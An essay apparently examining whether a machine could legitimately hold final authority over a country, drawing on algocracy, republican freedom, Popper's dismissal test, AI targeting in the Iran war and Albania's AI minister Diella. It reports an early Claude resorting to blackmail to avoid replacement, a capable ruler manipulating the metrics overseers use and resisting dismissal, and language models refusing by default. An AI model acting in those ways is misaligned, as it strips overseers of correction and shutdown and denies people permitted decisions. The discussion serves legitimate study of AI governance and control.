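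The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether human control was effective. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. These facts are well established, but the reason for the strike on the school is not.

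Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, as Newsweek recounted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

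A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, close to the benefits reviewer's minute, but many officers can work at once. If 50 of them divided the targets and worked around the clock, one officer could spend 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. A single commander who had to approve them all would have had less than a minute and a half for each. We can't tell from the number of strikes alone which of these is closer to what happened.

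If the intelligence was out of date, more time might not have helped either. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had picked the target using old maps and databases, with no AI involved. An officer who checks a machine's proposed target against the same outdated file the machine used will find that the two match. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which here would mean checking a newer source, such as a recent satellite picture.

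If the allegation of ignored warnings is true, it would be worse for the people in charge, because they would have had the information and not acted on it, and the machine would have been at most part of the cause. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision is compatible with all these possibilities, because it describes formal authority. To judge whether anyone had effective authority over the strike on Minab, an investigator would need to know how long the reviewers spent on that target, what they could see, and how many other targets they had refused that day.

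## What it would mean to live under a machine's authority

Suppose a country gives a machine final authority and the machine uses it well. Bridges stay up, courts treat similar cases alike, and nobody goes hungry. Where citizens disagree about values, the machine decides no more unfairly than parliament did. Nobody can appeal against its decisions or take its powers back. Since the decisions are good, any complaint has to be about the citizens' relationship with their ruler. They might not understand its reasons, they would live at its mercy, and they could never remove it.

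### Reasons nobody can follow

Algocracy is rule in which algorithms make or determine public decisions. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, gives the best-known argument that it undermines legitimacy. He focuses on opacity rather than privacy or data protection. An algorithm is opaque in his sense if people can't understand how it reaches its results, which may happen even when nobody is hiding anything. His argument is modelled on Estlund's discussion of rule by experts and is roughly as follows.

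1. Some public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Algorithms are increasingly good at finding the better ones.
3. So governments have a reason to hand more decisions to algorithms.
4. But decisions that bind people are legitimate only if those people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them.
5. The algorithms that perform best often leave people unable to do either.
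6. So the more governments rely on such algorithms, the less legitimate their decisions become.

Danaher calls this a threat because the reasons in steps 1 to 3 tempt governments to act in ways that lead to the loss of legitimacy in step 6. He considers two responses, resisting the algorithms and finding ways for people to accommodate them, and doubts that either would work without risking other things we value in public decision-making.

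Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that this oversimplifies what is wrong with opacity. On Volkov's account, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the government's duties to the public or of the public's rights. A minister who won't explain why she closed a hospital fails in a duty to its patients. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so it can't violate them by being opaque. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a different argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

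Volkov may be right that a machine owes nobody an explanation, but the people who install it and keep it running do. A minister who closes hospitals on the advice of an algorithm she can't explain has failed the patients as much as one who keeps her own reasons secret. Volkov's reply works best once the people who installed the machine are dead and nobody can switch it off. Nobody would then owe citizens an explanation, but that does not support giving a machine authority over them.

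Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, offers a more careful version of step 4. He thinks that when someone governs others and the stakes are high, three questions need good answers: what the power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. Reasonably competent citizens must also be able to check the answers to the last two, which he calls the publicity requirement. In his example, a town picks 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. One of them tells you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. You can't tell a constable from a busybody, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

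Publicity is easier than the full understanding that step 4 seems to require. Citizens need to know which rules a model applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it, but they don't need to follow its mathematics. Lazar thinks officials could already explain many systems in this way.

One objection is that people would rather have a medicine that works for unknown reasons than a weaker one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can show whether a medicine works, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. Rulers often can't test their decisions this way, and they often want different things from the people they rule. If a judge jails a defendant because a program predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. Nor can anyone check a decision about immigration the way a machine can check a mathematical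 proof that no human has followed.

Lazar also argues that even a wise and benign dictator's subjects have good reason to overthrow him "just because he's a dictator". In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) makes a related point about "aligned" AI systems, those whose goals match human values. Alignment ensures at most that a system uses power for good ends, not that it follows proper procedures or that anyone gave it the right to rule. By these standards, the machine in the thought experiment is a benign dictator.

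Lazar accepts that a good enough end can justify such power when nothing less objectionable would achieve it, so the objection is not absolute. A country that could escape famine only by obeying a machine should presumably obey it. His theory might also let citizens authorise a machine by vote. But he compares authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw, and the citizens in the thought experiment can't withdraw theirs. Thirty years after the vote, many of the people living under the machine would have had no say in authorising it.

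Lazar's other comparison is with a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is not quite exact, because the machine does well by skill, but a country that only obeyed it could take no more credit than the horoscope reader. Donahue has a similar worry about moral achievement.

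### The kindly master

A machine that explained everything would still be in charge. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave has to watch his master's moods and stay in favour. If freedom meant being left alone, he would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which is being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

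The machine in the thought experiment looks like a kindly master who rules a whole country instead of a household. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reaches this conclusion about a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor, if citizens have no effective way to contest and control what it does. Some of the slave's troubles might disappear, since a machine that starts each case afresh has no lasting moods to watch. But people would soon learn which phrases in an application got better results, and would have to use them.

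A supporter of machine rule can reply that engineers could build a machine that is unable to abuse its power, whereas the kindly master only chooses not to. Pettit objects to the capacity for arbitrary interference, which such a machine would lack.

This is a good reply for a machine that applies a narrow published rule, such as one that pays every pensioner the same amount. It is much weaker for a machine with final authority, which needs discretion to decide cases that no rule covers. Final authority in the full sense includes deciding who decides, so no outside body could enforce a limit on the machine. Its good behaviour would depend on its own design, much as the slave's comfort depends on the master's character.

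Someone would also have to design the machine. A colony could have a charter, written abroad, that nobody can amend and that specifies the governor's every act. The governor wouldn't dominate the colonists, since he would have no choices to make, but they wouldn't govern themselves either. In Pettit's later work, state power avoids domination only if citizens share control of it equally, and these colonists would have no control.

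Whether the machine's makers would dominate people depends on what they can still change about it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar suggests that a system very probably has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. If a company can retrain the machine, the company has the power. Lazar points to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The head of the firm that makes it can affect thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another, although nobody in those places elected him.

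The makers could give up their access, but a machine that nobody could update would go on applying its original assumptions to technologies and family arrangements that didn't exist when they built it. If it updated itself, nobody could be sure that the original limits would survive. The remaining option is for citizens to control the updates. That would avoid domination, but it would give citizens final authority, because they could change how the machine rules.

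Some philosophers think Pettit asks for too much. Lazar thinks that removing every possibility of interference is neither feasible nor desirable, and counts only actual wrongful interference and the risk of it as a loss of freedom. On that view, a machine that was extremely unlikely to abuse its power would take away very little freedom. Its subjects would still want to know how anyone had established that abuse was so unlikely.

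### Getting rid of a ruler

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that philosophers should ask how to organise government so that bad rulers do little damage and citizens can remove them without bloodshed. He thought philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. Rost argues that Popper's question becomes more pressing when the ruler is far more capable than the ruled.

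Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors, and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. But they all depend on the overseers being able to judge the bank's work for themselves. Rost expects the checks to fail together when a ruler is so capable that its overseers can't judge its work.

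Dismissal should remain more effective than the other checks because it requires less understanding. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's technique can still change surgeons, and voters can remove a government without knowing which of its policies made them poorer. As the gap in ability between people and the machine grows and people lose the means to correct particular decisions, they have to rely more on being able to end its authority. Rost calls correction and shutdown "the most important requirement", though he doesn't make this comparison.

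People also stand to lose less from a grant of power if they can revoke it. Suppose a country is 90% sure that a machine would govern well. A good machine would leave the country €10 billion a year better off than human government would, and a bad one would leave it €30 billion a year worse off. The table compares the results over 50 years if the grant is permanent and if citizens can dismiss a bad machine after five years.

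| | If the machine is good | If the machine is bad | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent grant | €500 billion gain | €1,500 billion loss | €300 billion gain |
| Grant that citizens can revoke | €500 billion gain | €150 billion loss | €435 billion gain |

A supporter of permanent rule can object that voters might dismiss a good machine by mistake. In this example, the revocable grant is still the better choice unless they would do so more than a third of the time. But if the country were 99% sure of the machine at the start, a 3% chance of wrongful dismissal would be enough to favour the permanent grant. This is the strongest argument for an irrevocable ruler, and it gets stronger as people get worse at judging the machine. However, people who can't judge a machine will struggle to become 99% sure of it. They could also reinstate a machine they had dismissed by mistake, but they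 couldn't undo a permanent grant.

People may have the formal power to dismiss a machine but be unable to use it. Rost points out that a very capable machine could anticipate and shape the statistics by which people judge it, and it might also be able to resist dismissal. An AI system is called corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down. Rost finds this idea paradoxical in a superintelligent ruler, which would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued being correctable, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. Engineers might build restraints that no amount of intelligence could defeat, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a superintelligent machine. Rost leaves open that a machine might choose to accept correction because it governs better when people trust it.

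In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but regards giving them high-stakes power irrevocably as a much larger step. It says that such decisions "warrant extreme caution" and that "wherever possible, we want to avoid making them now". The word "now" allows a later generation to decide differently. The document sets out one company's intentions and binds no government. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, which relies on the model valuing humans' ability to correct it. The early version of Claude that turned to blackmail when it was about to be replaced shows that training doesn't always instil that value.

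Anthropic also warns that people could grant irrevocable power by accident, and Rost describes how this might happen. A legislature sees a machine do well in one field and sensibly gives it another, then another. In a crisis the machine acts outside its mandate, succeeds, and the legislature approves afterwards. Or the boundary of the mandate is vague, as when a machine in charge of hospitals can't plan them without also planning housing. After enough of these steps, the officials who used to do the work have retired, and nobody can take the job back even though the law allows it.

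### What people might gain

The case against a benevolent machine usually compares it with a working democracy, but much of the world's population has never lived in one. Mao Zedong's policies led to a famine between 1958 and 1962 that killed tens of millions of people, while officials who reported the truth risked being punished as traitors. Mao's subjects couldn't understand his reasons, contest his decisions or dismiss him, so all the objections to the machine applied to him too. People who can't remove such a ruler would be better off under a machine that fed them, even if they could never remove it either.

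A machine might also prevent tyranny by refusing to help a tyrant. Tyrants need soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, commanders of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. This protection would disappear if machines took over the work of soldiers, police and clerks and obeyed whoever gave the orders. Anthropic's constitution therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately.

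This kind of protection requires machines that can refuse orders, which is much less than final authority. A single machine in charge of everything could make tyranny easier, because anyone who gained control of it would not need anyone else's cooperation. Rost points out that one ruling system is a single point of failure, and suggests that several systems might check one another.

Surveys suggest more support for machine rule than one might expect, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019 IE University in Madrid reported that about 25% of Europeans would let an AI make important decisions about how to run their country. In its 2021 survey, 51% favoured giving an AI some seats in their national parliament. This idea may have been more popular because an AI with a few seats could be outvoted. The Collective Intelligence Project's more recent survey likewise found less support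 for letting an AI overrule the authorities than for the view that it could decide better than elected representatives.

Even much larger majorities wouldn't settle who has the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish legitimacy from the public's belief in it, and warn that the two are especially likely to differ for automated systems. People tend to stop questioning institutions they use every day, and computers look objective. Volkswagen seemed an upstanding company until its misconduct became public. A country could similarly come to trust a machine without anyone having shown that it deserved trust.

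Public acceptance affects whether machine rule could last. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if people didn't recognise its right to govern. He points to social media companies, which gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise but still faced anger over who had put them in charge of public debate. He recommends that recognised public institutions make the rules, explain them in terms that local people find credible, and guarantee a real chance to challenge decisions. A machine with final authority could explain the rules credibly, but it could not guarantee a real chance to challenge its decisions.

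### Albania's minister, a year on

Diella, Albania's AI minister, has far less power than its title suggests. Prime Minister Rama promised to gradually transfer decisions about public procurement to it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. But the president made Rama legally responsible for Diella's "creation and functioning", wording quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Tirana Times (2025) traces this responsibility to Article 3 of the decree that made Rama prime minister.

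Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* describes a virtual ministry led by Diella, while AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concludes that the system was not really part of the government. Either way, the decree made a human answerable for running Diella but did not settle who would answer for a particular contract. An expert quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* worried about this, saying that politicians take responsibility, but people would hear that the machine was perfect and that they couldn't go against it.

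DESIblitz reports that Diella is meant to help officials draft contract terms, set conditions for bidders, set a maximum price and check documents, with a human expert signing off each time. The travel site AlbaniaVisit says Albanian law gives procurement decisions to human commissions, so parliament would have to change the law before a machine could make them. On this description, Diella would inform and recommend. DW, which quoted an IT specialist calling it "just a chatbot", found no evidence that it had any real role in decisions.

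The actress Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million over the use of her image and voice for Diella. She had agreed to let the government use them for a virtual assistant on its services website, but says she never agreed to their use for a minister. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026). A ruler with final authority would not be bound by the court's decision.

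Diella has done better as a chatbot. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that citizens can use 19 government services by speaking to it. Diella has also presented the government's new centralised purchasing system in a video. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that it handles about 20,000 interactions a day and describes its task as contributing to procurement reform, a much smaller role than awarding tenders, the power Rama first announced for it.

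### Who can overrule whom

A country might try several arrangements that fall between an assistant like Diella and a machine that nobody can remove. They differ in who can overrule whom.

| Arrangement | Who decides first | Who can overrule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine veto | People | The machine can block a decision but not replace it | It can't make a negligent government act |
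| Human veto | The machine | People can block a decision | They may approve whatever they are shown |
| Time-limited delegation | The machine | Nobody, until the term ends | Renewal may become automatic |
| Machine rule in a narrow field | The machine | Nobody within the field, but parliament can change or abolish it | The field may grow |

A machine veto would suit people who fear tyrants more than incompetence. The machine could block an order to arrest the opposition, but it couldn't order anyone's arrest. It also couldn't correct a failure to act, so it could stop a government from closing an ambulance station but not make it open one. The language models in Cheung's experiments tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, and a machine with that tendency would block many good decisions. If nobody could override the veto, the machine would also have final authority over everything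 it forbade. A milder version could be modelled on Britain's House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected chamber can pass them anyway. A machine with that power could force a government to defend a decision in public, but couldn't block the decision permanently.

A human veto formally keeps people in charge. Whether it does so in practice depends on the conditions for effective authority, which reviewers with a minute per case don't have. A veto works best when decisions are few, large and slow. A parliament that has six months to study a machine's plan for the railways could reject it for good reasons, but a president probably couldn't do the same if a machine recommended launching missiles and left six minutes to decide.

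The Roman dictatorship is the classic example of time-limited delegation. In an emergency the Romans could give one man sweeping powers for at most six months, to preserve the constitution rather than change it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and because he would face their judgement afterwards. It stopped working when those conditions weakened, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

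A machine has no private life to return to and may not care what people think of it, so its term would have to end automatically. Its orders might carry digital signatures that expired on a fixed date, after which banks and courts would reject them unless parliament had voted to renew. Citizens could then remove the machine by letting its term lapse, whereas a power of dismissal would require them to organise against it. This would work only if people could still run the country themselves. A government that took this seriously would turn the machine off for a few weeks each year and do the work itself, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand to keep up their skills.

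Machines already have the final say over some decisions in sport. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras in 2025, and players can't appeal against the cameras' calls. Hardly anyone regards this as tyranny, because everyone agrees what "out" means, anyone can test the cameras' accuracy, and the club can bring the line judges back. But the system still needed a person who could notice when it failed and had the authority to step in. During a match that summer, an operator switched off part of it by mistake and it missed a ball that was clearly out. The umpire had to stop play and order the players to replay the point.

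Rost suggests restricting machine authority to fields where people can judge it by its results, which is also where Raz's test of authority is easiest to apply. Few public decisions fall wholly into such a field. In the Albanian bridge example, engineers could agree on how to test whether a design would carry the traffic, and a machine might reasonably make the final decision on which bids passed. No similar test could settle how many local jobs would justify a higher price, so a minister would still have to make that choice and defend it. A person would also have to oversee the boundary between the two decisions, because a machine that ruled on safety could reject almost any bid by setting the safety margin high enough.
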